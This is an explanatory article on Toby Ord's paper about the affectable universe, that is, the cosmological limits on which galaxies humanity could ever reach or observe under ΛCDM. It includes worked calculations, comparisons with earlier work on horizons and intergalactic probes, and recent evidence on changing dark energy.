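# Toby Ord's affectable universe and the limits of what humanity could ever reach

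## Ord's paper and the physics of an expanding universe

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. As a result, astronomers can see a great many galaxies that nothing leaving Earth today, not even light, will ever reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the light we see from these galaxies left them billions of years ago, and nobody here will ever see them as they are now. A signal sent today to affect one of them would face a much harder journey than that light did.

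In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) works out which parts of the universe people on Earth can observe, which parts they can still influence, and how both change with time. Ord was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had just published a book on the risk of human extinction. The paper ends with the Extreme Deep Field, a Hubble Space Telescope picture in which most of the places are already out of reach. The largest galaxies in it are as close as 6 billion light years, and the faintest dots are as far as 30 billion.

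Ord wrote the paper partly to clear up confusion about these limits. He complains that many discussions treat the edge of the observable universe as the only limit, and that even professional astrophysicists get the limits wrong. He therefore distinguishes nine spheres around the Earth, all but one of which mark a limit on cause and effect, and considers what they mean for a civilisation that might one day spread between galaxies. He wrote for outsiders as well as physicists, and readers need only square roots, integrals and a spreadsheet to follow the calculations. None of the spheres covers the whole universe, and cosmologists generally believe that the pattern of galaxies continues much the same outside them.

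The most important sphere here is the affectable universe, Ord's name for everything that a light signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach. Cosmologists already called its edge the event horizon, but they usually define it from the standpoint of an observer who stays in place and waits for light to arrive. Ord wanted a name based on what people can do.

### Expansion and distance

Distant galaxies are receding from the Milky Way at speeds proportional to their distance, so a galaxy three times as far away recedes three times as fast. Cosmologists explain this by the stretching of the space between galaxies, which carries them apart like marks on a stretching rubber band. If we trace the expansion backwards, everything comes together about 13.8 billion years ago, at the Big Bang. Ord measures time from that point and leaves out inflation, a hypothetical burst of much faster expansion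 that may have come before.

The scale factor, a(t), measures the stretching by giving the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now, was close to 0 just after the Big Bang, and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Proper distance is what a chain of rulers laid end to end across space at a single moment would measure. Comoving distance is proper distance divided by the scale factor. A galaxy that is 10 billion light years away today was at a proper distance of 5 billion light years when the scale factor was one half, and will be at 20 billion when the scale factor reaches 2. Its comoving distance is 10 billion light years throughout. Galaxies also drift a little through space, but this hardly matters over billions of light years, so comoving distance works like a map grid with the galaxies pinned to it. Distances from here on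 are comoving unless the text says otherwise.

Light stretches along with the space it crosses. Astronomers call this redshift, written z, and 1 + z is the factor by which the wavelength has grown. Light arriving with a redshift of 1.8 left its galaxy when cosmic distances were a little over a third of what they are today. Galaxies now crossing the event horizon have roughly this redshift, according to the *Encyclopedia*.

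The expansion of the universe does not stretch objects that are bound together tightly enough. Ord compares a group of galaxies to two weights joined by a spring and lying on a rubber sheet. If the spring is strong enough, the weights stay the same distance apart however far the sheet stretches. Gravity acts as the spring for planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies, and electrical forces do the same for atoms. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which by Ord's count has 54 other members. Expansion will never pull that group apart, but it does carry the group away from its neighbours. Even the largest bound clusters have radii of only about 10 million light years, which is tiny compared with the distances that set these limits.

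How fast the scale factor grows depends on what space contains. Matter thins out as space expands, so when all distances double, its density falls to an eighth. Cosmologists attribute the observed acceleration to a second, unknown component called dark energy. In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, dark energy is a cosmological constant (Λ, or lambda), which means that its density never changes. CDM stands for cold dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter. While matter was dense, its gravity slowed the expansion. As matter thinned, the effect of dark energy came to exceed that of matter, and about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang the expansion began to speed up. Once matter is spread so thin that its effect is negligible, distances will grow by a fixed percentage in each equal period of time. On Ord's figures, they will eventually double every 12 billion years.

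Ord acknowledges that everything in the paper depends on this model. Measurements had determined its main parameters to within about 1 per cent, but he calls it unsettled science and notes that some evidence already counted against it. If the acceleration does not last, the limits may not hold and the analysis will need redoing.

### Light cones

Nothing travels faster than light, so light marks the limit of what any event can influence. Picture a flash at one place and moment. Its light spreads outward, and all the places and times that this light, or anything slower, can get to make up the event's future light cone. The past light cone runs the other way and holds all the places and times from which something could have reached the event. (The name comes from diagrams with time running upwards, in which the light's path traces a cone.)

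In static space, an event's future light cone widens forever. Suppose two stars explode at the same moment, 10 billion light years apart. Their light meets halfway after 5 billion years, and from then on both explosions can affect some of the same places. The futures of any two events eventually overlap in this way, however far apart the events are. *A Thousand Problems in Cosmology* (2013), a collection of worked exercises, similarly concludes that a static, eternal universe whose galaxies shone forever would have no event horizons, which are limits on what an observer could ever see.

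Expansion changes this because light has to cross a grid whose squares keep growing. In a short time dt light always covers a proper distance c dt, where c is its speed, but on the comoving grid that counts for only c dt / a(t). Adding up the steps gives the comoving distance light covers between two times:

distance = c ∫ dt / a(t)

Light can eventually reach every galaxy only if this sum grows without limit. It would do so if space held only matter, because the scale factor would grow as time to the power 2/3, more and more slowly, and the sum would grow as time to the power 1/3. Dark energy limits the sum by making the expansion accelerate. Once distances double every 12 billion years, light covers half as much of the grid in each such period as it did in the one before, and a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, continued forever, never adds up to more than one. On a diagram with comoving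 distance running across and time running up, the light ray bends upwards until it is almost vertical, approaching a line it never crosses.

The same formula explains why we can see galaxies that we can never reach. When space had a tenth of its present scale, light crossed ten comoving light years every year. Light arriving today travelled during that early period and could have come from as far as 46.4 billion light years away, whereas light leaving today can reach only 16.5 billion light years.

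The regions that two events can affect may therefore never overlap. If two explosions happened today 40 billion light years apart, the light from each could only ever reach places within 16.5 billion light years, measured by today's distances. That would leave a gap of 7 billion light years between them that light from neither explosion would ever enter.

The limit of what we can reach lies beyond the Hubble sphere, the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light. Davis and Lineweaver explain why in *Expanding Confusion* (2003). When a galaxy recedes faster than light, the light it sends toward Earth at first gets farther away from us, because the space ahead of it grows faster than the light can cross it. But the Hubble sphere is also moving outward. Once it overtakes the light, the light starts getting closer to Earth and finally arrives. Outgoing signals can catch up with galaxies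 in a similar way. In the model Davis and Lineweaver use, galaxies beyond a redshift of about 1.46 recede faster than light, and the event horizon lies at about 1.8, so galaxies between those two values are still within reach.

### Two definitions of one boundary

The distance formula depends on when a signal departs and arrives, but not on its direction. Given endless time, a signal leaving Earth now therefore gets exactly as far as the farthest place from which a signal leaving now could ever reach Earth. The event horizon can be defined passively, by the farthest place whose present events Earth will someday see, or actively, by the farthest place Earth can affect from now on. Helbig (2015), in *conditions for cosmic horizons*, gives both definitions and notes that symmetry makes them the same sphere.

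Ord accepts that the two definitions always agree but argues that the choice between them still matters. People care about what they can still influence for obvious reasons, but it is hard to say why anyone should care whether an event in a galaxy billions of light years away is happening right now or happened a million years ago. He also suggests that the passive definition has made it harder for cosmologists to see how important the boundary is.

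Some of the literature supports Ord's view. Ellis and Uzan (2016), in *Causal structures in inflation*, define the event horizon as the surface that separates events an observer will eventually be able to see from those the observer never will. They correctly stress that such horizons "play no role at all in observational cosmology", because they concern only the far future. *Interrelated realities*, a 1971 exchange of letters in *Physics Today*, contains an even plainer example. One letter discusses a rocket that accelerates forever, which has an event horizon even in static space because light sent after a certain moment never catches it. The letter describes both the region the crew could ever see and the region they could ever affect, and calls the second "less empirically significant".

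But not everyone defines the event horizon passively. Davis and Lineweaver first define it as the distance light can travel from a given time to the end of time, which is the active version, and then explain it in terms of what an observer will see. *Horizons*, a page from Trodden's lectures on cosmology, also defines it by the events that someone sending a signal can influence. Ord offers no historical evidence that the passive wording held anyone back, so this part of his case is best read as a guess.

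### What earlier work already contained

Rindler introduced the terms "event horizon" and "particle horizon" in *Visual Horizons in World Models* (1956), a paper that grew out of a doctoral thesis in London. The particle horizon is the edge of the observable universe. As *The Cosmic Horizon* (2007) restates it, Rindler's event horizon divides all events into those a given observer has seen, sees or will see, and those the observer can never see. The original definition was therefore about what an observer can see rather than what they can affect.

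Rees's *Concluding Perspective* (2001) describes a series of horizons, each farther from direct experience than the last. The series runs from galaxies too faint for present telescopes, to galaxies whose light has not yet had time to arrive, to galaxies whose light never will, and finally to galaxies in separate universes. Rees uses it to argue that talk of other universes can count as science, since no step seems to mark where science stops. Every step concerns what can be observed. At the third step, Rees says of distant galaxies in an accelerating universe that "if their light hasn't yet reached us, it never will". Under ΛCDM that is too strong, because light from many galaxies now outside the observable universe is still on its way and will reach us. Rees is among the people Ord thanks.

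Davis and Lineweaver collected 25 quotations containing similar errors or easily misread statements from textbooks, popular books and journals. The list includes Richard Feynman, Steven Weinberg and Rindler, who is quoted for his unease about particles that separate faster than light. Ord cites the collection as evidence that experts get these limits wrong.

After astronomers discovered the acceleration in the late 1990s, some physicists took up the passive question again. In *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy*, Loeb asked what the greatest age is at which we will ever see a distant source. Others asked Ord's active question well before he did. In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (2005), Heyl calculated that a rocket could reach galaxies seen today at redshifts of up to 1.7, or up to 0.65 if the crew wanted to come home. *The Adventures of the Rocketeer* (2009) follows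 a traveller trying to get as far as possible in universes with different contents.

The closest forerunner is a wall chart that Gott, Jurić and colleagues published in *A Map of the Universe* (2005). They calculated that a light signal sent now would travel 4,740 megaparsecs (about 15.5 billion light years) in unlimited time, and called this distance the "outward limit of reachability". They drew it as a circle on one of their maps and estimated that today's radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total. They also stated that many visible galaxies are too far away for anyone here to visit or signal. Their radius is a little smaller than Ord's because they used earlier measurements of what the universe contains. Ord also thanks Max Tegmark, one of the map's authors, but does not include the map, or the papers by Rindler and Heyl, in his references.

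Ord says that, to his knowledge, the region inside the event horizon had no official name. His claim holds in a narrow sense, since Gott and colleagues named only the limit, but the idea was already in print with a figure attached. Ord coins "eventually observable universe" for the region that will become visible from here after unlimited waiting. He notes that cosmologists already call its edge the future visibility limit, which is the term on the map. He had also used the affectable universe before, in an appendix to his book *The Precipice* (2020). There he proposed it as a fourth level for the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Earlier proposals for a fourth level had used "the universe", which no civilisation could ever settle.

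Ord's boldest claim concerns the ultimately observable universe, the region that could be seen by observers who leave now and travel anywhere in the affectable universe. He writes that he has never seen it discussed elsewhere. Gott and colleagues consider only what an observer can see by waiting in one place, and Davis and Lineweaver also describe horizons centred on a stationary observer, so neither group described this region before him.

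## The affectable universe and the three observable regions

All four of Ord's main regions follow from one length, the farthest that light can ever travel. Under ΛCDM, a ray of light that left our location at the Big Bang and never hit anything would cover a comoving distance that approaches 62.9 billion light years but never exceeds it. Every other ray covers part of this distance, and a ray that sets off later misses the early part, when light covers comoving distance fastest.

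Now take a ray that has been travelling since the Big Bang and passes through here today. So far it has covered 46.4 billion light years, so nothing from farther away can have reached us yet. It has 16.5 billion left, however long it keeps going, and nothing that leaves Earth alongside it can get farther. The two distances add up to the ray's whole journey:

46.4 + 16.5 = 62.9

The radii of the observable and affectable universes add up to the same total at every date. As time passes, light has covered more of that distance and has less left to cover, so the observable universe grows and the affectable universe shrinks by the same amount. They were equal in size when the universe was about 4.1 billion years old. Before then, a civilisation could have reached galaxies that it could not yet see when it set out.

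| Region | What sets its edge | Radius (billion light years) | Volume (observable universe = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | Light that leaves here now and travels forever | 16.5 | 0.045 |
| Observable universe | Light that left at the Big Bang and arrives here now | 46.4 | 1 |
| Eventually observable universe | Light that left at the Big Bang and arrives here at any time | 62.9 | 2.5 |
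| Ultimately observable universe | Light that left at the Big Bang and meets a traveller who leaves here now | 79.4 | 5.0 |

The volumes in the last column come from cubing the ratio of the radii. For the affectable universe this gives (16.5/46.4)³, or about 0.045, hence Ord's claim that we could affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. Treating this share of the volume as a share of the galaxies assumes that galaxies are spread evenly. They are not evenly spread nearby, but cosmologists often treat matter as roughly even on scales above 300 million light years, and these regions are far larger.

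At the edge of the observable universe, the most we could detect is hot gas just after the Big Bang, in places where galaxies formed only later. We can't see even this gas with light, because the universe was opaque for its first 380,000 years. Light could have covered almost a billion light years of its total journey in that time, so we can see only about 45 billion light years with telescopes. Ord still uses the larger radius for the observable universe because neutrinos or gravitational waves might bring us information from the full distance.

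The eventually observable universe is also a limit only in principle, because expansion will keep stretching the light that arrives. After about 2 trillion years, even gamma rays from other groups of galaxies would have wavelengths longer than the whole region is wide, so no instrument could detect them.

An observer can see past 62.9 billion light years only by moving. A traveller at almost the speed of light could get nearly 16.5 billion light years from here and eventually see another 62.9 billion light years ahead, so the ultimately observable universe extends 79.4 billion light years from us. No single traveller could see all of it, because each one can still see only 62.9 billion light years from where they are. Ord compares the travellers to climbers choosing between equally tall mountains, who would see equally far but over different areas. He suggests that the edge of the ultimately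 observable universe is the boundary that matters when philosophers of science ask whether something is observable in principle.

Ord gives the example of a trip to the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, which he says would eventually bring about 2.5 billion new galaxies into view. That looks about four times too high. Extending the observable sphere by 50 million light years in every direction would add roughly that many galaxies, but the trip only shifts the sphere, which adds a quarter as many in front and loses the same number behind.

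### Working out the 16.5 billion light years

The affectable radius is the comoving distance that light can cover from now on, which is c ∫ dt / a(t) from today to the infinite future, where a(t) is the scale factor. Evaluating this integral directly requires the scale factor at every future date, so it is easier to integrate over the scale factor instead of time.

The expansion rate, H, is the fraction by which cosmic distances grow per unit of time. In a short time dt the scale factor therefore grows by da = aH dt, which means that dt = da/(aH). Putting this into the integral gives

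radius = c ∫ da / (a²H), from a = 1 to infinity.

Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, the encyclopedia chapter cited earlier, calculates the event horizon from an equivalent integral. The remaining task is to find H, and for this cosmologists use the Friedmann equation, which follows from general relativity and relates the expansion rate to what space contains. With Ord's values it becomes

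H = H₀ √(0.308/a³ + 0.692)

The Hubble constant, H₀, is the universe's current expansion rate. Ord uses 1/(14.4 billion years), so cosmic distances now grow by one part in 14.4 billion each year. Astronomers usually express this rate as a speed per distance, here about 68 kilometres per second for each megaparsec (3.26 million light years).

The other two numbers, 0.308 and 0.692, are today's densities of matter (including dark matter) and dark energy, as fractions of the critical density, at which space is flat on large scales. They add up to 1 because space appears to be flat. Matter thins out as the volume of space grows, so 0.308 is divided by a³. The dark energy term stays at 0.692 because the density of a cosmological constant doesn't change. Radiation makes up only about 0.0001 of today's total and thins even faster than matter, so a calculation about the future can leave it out.

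One substitution then makes the infinite future manageable. Let x = 1/a, so that x is 1 today and falls to 0 as space expands without limit. The factor da/a² turns into dx, apart from a minus sign that reverses the limits, and the integral becomes

radius = (c/H₀) ∫₀¹ dx / √(0.308x³ + 0.692)

The factor in front, c/H₀, is 14.4 billion light years. What remains is the area under a smooth curve between 0 and 1, and five points are enough to find it:

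| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the curve | 1.202 | 1.198 | 1.170 | 1.103 | 1.000 |

Simpson's rule, a standard way of estimating such areas, weights the five heights by 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1 and, with this spacing, divides the total by 12:

(1.202 + 4.792 + 2.340 + 4.412 + 1.000) / 12 ≈ 1.146

Multiplying 14.4 by 1.146 gives 16.5 billion light years. Ord recommends a spreadsheet with about 6,000 rows, but it also covers the early universe, where the quantities change enormously and radiation matters. Taking the same integral from x = 1 upwards and including radiation gives 46.4 billion light years, the radius of the observable universe.

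Earlier calculations agree closely. Heyl found 1.123 for the same area, using 0.27 for matter and 0.73 for dark energy. Gott and colleagues expressed their distances in multiples of c/H₀ and got 3.38 for the light's journey so far, 1.12 for the part still to come and 4.50 for the total. As in Ord's figures, the first two add up to the third. Their distance of 15.5 billion light years is shorter than Ord's. About two thirds of the difference comes from their higher Hubble constant, which makes c/H₀ about 13.8 billion light years, and the rest comes from their densities.

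### Galaxies that recede faster than light

The 14.4 billion light years in this calculation is also the radius of the Hubble volume, the region inside the Hubble sphere. Galaxies outside it recede faster than light, and many writers have wrongly concluded from this that we can never see or affect them. That would be true if H kept its present value forever, because the curve would then have a height of 1 all the way along and light leaving today could reach exactly 14.4 billion light years.

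But H is falling, even though the universe's expansion is speeding up. Davis points out that H is the scale factor's rate of growth divided by the scale factor itself, and the scale factor is increasing proportionally faster than its rate of growth. Any given galaxy recedes faster over time, but successive galaxies crossing a fixed proper distance from us do so at lower and lower speeds. As matter thins out, H will settle at about 83 per cent of its present value. Because H is falling, light can travel beyond the Hubble volume.

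A galaxy 15 billion light years away is receding at about 1.04 times the speed of light, but with the values above, a light signal sent today would reach it in about 41 billion years. Ord explains that the expanding space behind the signal carries it away from us too, so the signal can also recede from us faster than light and catch up with the galaxy.

Treating the Hubble volume as the limit excludes about a third of the galaxies that light could still reach, because it holds only about two thirds of the volume of the affectable universe. Davis and Lineweaver suggest two historical reasons for the mistake. In special relativity, an object's redshift becomes infinite as its speed approaches that of light, which can lead people to treat that speed as the limit of what is visible. And in the once popular steady state theory, in which the universe expands exponentially and always looks the same,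 the Hubble sphere and the event horizon coincide. In our universe, they will come to coincide at a proper distance of about 17.3 billion light years, once matter has thinned out.

That last number may explain a figure common in popular writing. An article on the science website Big Think puts the limit of what we can reach at 18 billion light years and the reachable share of the observable universe at 6 per cent. The percentage is (18/46)³, so the disagreement with Ord comes entirely from the radius. The article gives no calculation for the 18 billion, which does not fit its other figures. It puts the edge of the observable universe at 46 billion light years and the limit of what we will ever see at 61 billion, so a signal sent today could reach only the difference, 15 billion.

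Different measurements of the Hubble constant do not explain the error either. Big Think quotes 67 and 74 kilometres per second per megaparsec, which with Ord's densities give 16.7 and 15.1 billion light years. A distance of 18 billion light years would require a value of about 62. However, Big Think also says that the expansion rate may eventually fall to 55, and the speed of light divided by that rate is 17.8 billion light years. The 18 billion figure may therefore be the distance to the event horizon in the far future, mistakenly given as today's, though this is only a guess.

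### Visible but out of reach

Galaxies with redshifts above 1.8 lie outside the affectable universe, even though many are clearly visible through telescopes. The light now arriving from a galaxy at exactly that redshift left it about 10 billion years ago. If astronomers kept watching forever, they would see the galaxy's history only up to what is happening there today. Events there already appear to happen almost three times slower than they really do, and they would appear slower and slower over time.

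For more distant galaxies, the last moment we will ever see is already in the past. Ord considers a galaxy about 31.5 billion light years away, half the total distance light can ever travel. We could watch it forever and see only its first 4.1 billion years. After that moment, nothing that happened in that galaxy or the Milky Way could ever affect the other. Light it has sent toward us in the nearly 10 billion years since then will never arrive.

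A probe that leaves today at almost the speed of light can return, or send back a radio report, from at most about 8.2 billion light years away. This is half the 16.5 billion light years that light has left to travel, because the trips out and back have to share that distance. A probe that goes farther can still reach a galaxy and land there, but neither it nor any message it sends can ever return.

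Heyl's rocket calculations show that the return leg of such a journey would take much longer than the outward leg. A crew that turned back at 90 per cent of the maximum distance would spend about 9 billion years going out, by clocks in the Milky Way, and get home 36 billion years after leaving. If they went to 99 per cent, the outward trip would take 11 billion years and the whole journey 72 billion. Space expands so much during the trip that almost all the extra time is spent coming home, and a crew that went all the way to the limit would never get back.

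Whether a message can ever reach us depends on when it leaves as well as where it starts. If someone in a galaxy 12 billion light years away sends us a signal today, it will arrive. But if we send a probe to the same galaxy, its report will never reach us, because by the time the probe arrives, the expansion of the universe will have carried the galaxy too far away for light leaving it then to get here. We could hear from people who already live there, but if we replied, their answer could never reach us.

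Any two places within a radius of 8.2 billion light years of us are at most 16.5 billion light years apart, so a signal leaving either one now could reach the other. Ord notes that this sphere is the largest region for which this is true. It has an eighth of the volume of the affectable universe and contains about 2 billion galaxies.

### What it would mean to be alone

Ord argues that whether we are alone in the observable universe may not be the most useful question. If no other life ever arose within 46.4 billion light years, we could not detect any from Earth now, but we might later, because light from more distant places is still on its way. Our descendants could also travel toward whoever lives there, who might be travelling toward them. To be sure that humanity could never interact with anyone, Ord says, we would have to be alone in the ultimately observable universe, which extends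 out to 79.4 billion light years.

This condition is so strict because it allows for civilisations that start spreading immediately after the Big Bang, when a signal could still travel 62.9 billion light years. None could start that early, since there were no stars or planets yet, and Ord acknowledges that how far a civilisation can reach depends heavily on when it begins. A civilisation that sets out today can affect Earth only if it is within 16.5 billion light years of us. It can affect places that we could also affect only if it is within 33.0 billion light years, because beyond that distance its affectable universe does not overlap with ours.

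It also follows that we may never meet anyone even if we are not alone in the observable universe. A civilisation that begins to spread today from 40 billion light years away is well inside the observable universe, but its future actions and ours can never affect the same place, just as the two explosions at that distance described earlier cannot.

By Ord's formulas, a civilisation can meet ours only if its distance from us is less than the radius of its affectable universe when it sets out plus the 16.5 billion light years we can still cover. If it set out a billion years after the Big Bang, it could have reached 43.6 billion light years, so the two could meet from as far apart as 60.1 billion. For a civilisation that set out about 4.8 billion years after the Big Bang, the maximum distance falls to 46.4 billion light years, the radius of today's observable universe. A civilisation that set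 out later could meet us only if it started inside the region we can already observe. Considering possible neighbours beyond that region therefore matters only if some civilisation began to spread in roughly the first third of the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang.

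## How speed, time and dark energy change what can be reached

The speed of light sets the edge of the affectable universe, but a civilisation that wants to settle other galaxies has to send matter, which travels more slowly. The settleable region is the part of the affectable universe that spacecraft of a given top speed could reach. Its size depends on that speed and on whether the craft can maintain it. Both regions also depend on how space will expand in the future, which nobody can observe.

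### Speed

Suppose a craft always moves at a fixed fraction f of the speed of light, relative to the galaxies it is passing. In any period it covers f times the comoving distance that light does, so its total range is also f times that of light. The volume within reach is therefore proportional to the cube of f. At 10 per cent of light speed, a civilisation could reach galaxies up to 1.65 billion light years away, which are a thousandth of the galaxies in the affectable universe.

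This rule treats galaxies as evenly spread, which Ord says is a poor approximation below about 2 per cent of light speed. Craft that slow would never get beyond 300 million light years or so, and the number of galaxies they could reach would depend on how nearby galaxies are distributed. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, a craft starting from Earth's position might not escape the Milky Way.

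A craft also needs thrust to keep up a constant speed, because it slows down when its engines are off. The galaxies it meets are receding in the direction it is going, so it passes each one more slowly than the last. Its momentum relative to the galaxies around it falls in proportion to 1/a, where a is the scale factor. (Light loses momentum in the same way, but its speed can't change, so its wavelength stretches.) A craft coasting after launch at 50 per cent of light speed would slow to 28 per cent by the time cosmic distances had doubled, and to 14 per cent once they had doubled again.

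To find how far it gets, we can put this falling speed into the integral for the affectable radius. With x = 1/a as before, the speed as a fraction of light speed is

v = 0.577x / √(1 + 0.333x²)

and the distance is

radius = (c/H₀) ∫₀¹ v dx / √(0.308x³ + 0.692)

The integral comes to about 0.299, and multiplying it by 14.4 billion light years gives a coasting craft a reach of 4.3 billion light years. A craft that stayed at 50 per cent of the speed of light would reach 8.2 billion. Coasting nearly halves the distance and reduces the reachable volume to a seventh.

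This explains most of a large disagreement between two papers from the same institute. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation could launch probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. They considered three launch speeds, based on the speeds from which fission, fusion and antimatter rockets could brake on arrival. The last column below applies the cube rule to Ord's unrounded estimate of 17.5 billion affectable galaxies.

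| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Armstrong and Sandberg: farthest distance (billion light years) | Armstrong and Sandberg: galaxies | Ord's rule: galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 2.2 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 9 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 17 billion |

At 50 per cent of the speed of light, Ord's rule gives nearly 19 times as many reachable galaxies as Armstrong and Sandberg's paper. A factor of 7 comes from their assumption that probes coast, moving freely after one push at the start. With their values for the Hubble constant and the densities, the coasting integral above gives the same distance as their paper. They also count only "bright" galaxies. Their totals imply about 0.0004 of these per cubic million light years, while Ord uses 0.0009, which accounts for another factor of about 2.2. Their older measurements of the expansion account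 for a further factor of 1.2.

Coasting reduces a probe's reach much less at very high launch speeds. A probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed has so much momentum that cosmic distances must grow twelvefold before it slows to 50 per cent. With Armstrong and Sandberg's values, it reaches about two thirds of the volume it would reach at constant speed, whereas a probe launched at 80 per cent reaches less than a quarter.

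Ord also disagrees with Armstrong and Sandberg about how to travel. He suggests breaking the journey into many shorter trips and getting back up to full speed at the start of each. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer to aim a separate probe directly at every galaxy, because zigzagging between stars and galaxies would take longer. For slower craft, Ord's method looks better. If a probe launched at 50 per cent of the speed of light stopped just once, when cosmic distances had doubled, and set off again at the same speed, it would get 5.4 billion light years instead of 4.3 and could reach twice the volume. The stop would add very little time, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that it would take only 31 years to dismantle a planet like Mercury and build the solar collectors to power new launches.

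Braking from high speed is a serious problem. Even a 30-gram payload would need about 31 tonnes of fission rocket to stop from half the speed of light. Both papers point out that coasting helps, since a probe on a very long journey arrives slowly and needs little fuel to stop. Neither paper shows that such journeys are practical. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that if space held ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, even getting beyond the Local Group would be difficult.

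### Time

Travellers could get to most of the reachable galaxies fairly soon by cosmic standards. Ord calculates that travellers who leave now at a constant speed could get to half of the galaxies they will ever reach within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion and 99 per cent within 100 billion. These percentages are the same at any constant speed above about 2 per cent of light speed, although slower travellers can reach far fewer galaxies in total. Stars will still be shining when the travellers arrive, because the smallest ones burn for trillions of years.

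Expansion eventually isolates every group of galaxies from the rest. Ord calculates that this will happen to the Local Group at about 150 billion years, when the affectable universe will have shrunk to a comoving radius of about 6 million light years. He cites two earlier estimates of 100 and 175 billion years. He counts the 150 billion years from the Big Bang in his table and from today in his text, but the difference is small compared with the spread of the estimates. For spacecraft limited to 2 per cent of light speed, isolation comes at around 80 billion years.

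Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. In the era of connection, a spreading civilisation has to reach distant galaxies before they become inaccessible. Neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, which would help them coordinate. But a war or a destructive ideology could also spread between them. Ord suggests that settlers would want to leave each outpost in good shape, since nobody could come back to correct it.

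In the era of isolation, each group has only its own galaxies, about a billionth of what was once affectable. The Local Group will consist of the merged Milky Way and Andromeda galaxies and some dwarf galaxies, which will have joined them within about 450 billion years. A disaster in one group can no longer harm any other. The inhabitants of each group have trillions of years before their stars go out, but there is a limit to the size of what they can build, because anything that drifts more than 17.3 billion light years away, in proper distance, can never return.

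### The Hubble constant

All these figures assume ΛCDM with particular measured values, and astronomers disagree about one of them, the Hubble constant. They infer a value of about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec from the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from the early universe, but about 73 from nearby stars and supernovae. *Thermodynamic reconstruction in observationally constrained dynamical dark energy models* (Alam, 2026) reports that the gap is more than 5σ. Sigma (σ) measures how far a result lies from what a model predicts, in units of the expected random error. A gap of 3σ would arise by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

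The dispute makes only a modest difference to the affectable universe. With Ord's densities, raising the Hubble constant from 67 to 73 would shrink the radius from 16.7 to 15.3 billion light years and the volume by about 23 per cent. Lahav and Shah (2026) point out in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that letting dark energy vary doesn't resolve the dispute.

### What dark energy has to do for the limit to hold

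Dark energy's future behavior matters far more, because it determines whether there is a limit at all. Cosmologists describe dark energy with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is constant, the density of dark energy is proportional to a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor of the universe. Ordinary matter has w = 0 and thins out as 1/a³, while a cosmological constant has w = −1 and doesn't thin out.

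The affectable radius is c ∫ da/(a²H), and H is proportional to the square root of the total density. Once dark energy dominates, the quantity inside the integral therefore changes as

a^((3w − 1)/2)

The sum stays finite over infinite time only if this exponent is below −1, which requires w to be below −1/3. A cosmological constant gives an exponent of −2 and therefore a limit, while matter alone gives −1/2 and no limit. The expansion also accelerates only if the universe's dominant component has w below −1/3, so the limit holds only if the acceleration continues.

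If w is between −1 and −1/3, the future looks broadly like the one Ord describes, but somewhat more of the universe is within reach. If w were −0.9 forever and nothing else changed, the affectable radius would be about 19 billion light years.

If dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, w, is below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands. The scale factor then reaches infinity in a finite time, but first the expansion tears apart clusters, galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Cosmologists call this the Big Rip. With a constant w of −1.1, it would come in a little over 110 billion years, before the era of isolation would otherwise begin. Ord notes that a civilisation in such a universe would have to be much less patient.

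If w stays above −1/3, light that leaves today can eventually reach any galaxy. Ord doubts that this would give anyone unlimited resources. Most matter may have decayed before travellers arrive, and what remains might take more energy to collect than it would yield. Other civilisations would also be spreading, and if there is any chance of one arising on a given planet, a large enough universe contains many. Each would probably end up with a finite share. Ord thinks a civilisation in such a universe might still be able to perform an infinite amount of computation with a finite supply of energy, using a scheme the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979. The limits in ΛCDM seem to rule this scheme out.

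The universe could also stop expanding and collapse. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes this "Big Crunch" as a remote possibility if dark energy keeps weakening and gravity takes over. But weakening would not be enough in a spatially flat universe. The expansion rate depends on the total density, so expansion stops only if that total falls to zero. Because matter's density is always positive, dark energy's density would have to become negative, which is a much stronger claim than that dark energy is fading. In a collapsing universe, the time left before the end would limit what anyone could reach.

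### Evidence that dark energy is changing

When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. Since 2024, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey run from a telescope in Arizona, has produced evidence that w may be changing. DESI maps galaxies and measures a faint regularity in their spacing left by sound waves in the early universe. Cosmologists know the true length of this pattern, so they can work out distances from its apparent size. The second set of results, *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), used 14 million galaxies.

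Cosmologists combine these distances with the microwave background and with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness they can estimate. Lahav and Shah explain that ΛCDM fits each kind of data well separately, but with different densities of matter. The DESI distances are about 2 per cent shorter than ΛCDM predicts when it is matched to the microwave background, while nearby supernovae look about 2 per cent too far away. A model in which w varies fits all three better:

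| Data combined | Preference for varying dark energy, 2025 | After supernova revisions |
|---|---|---|
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1σ | |
| The same with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ | |
| The same with Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| The same with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

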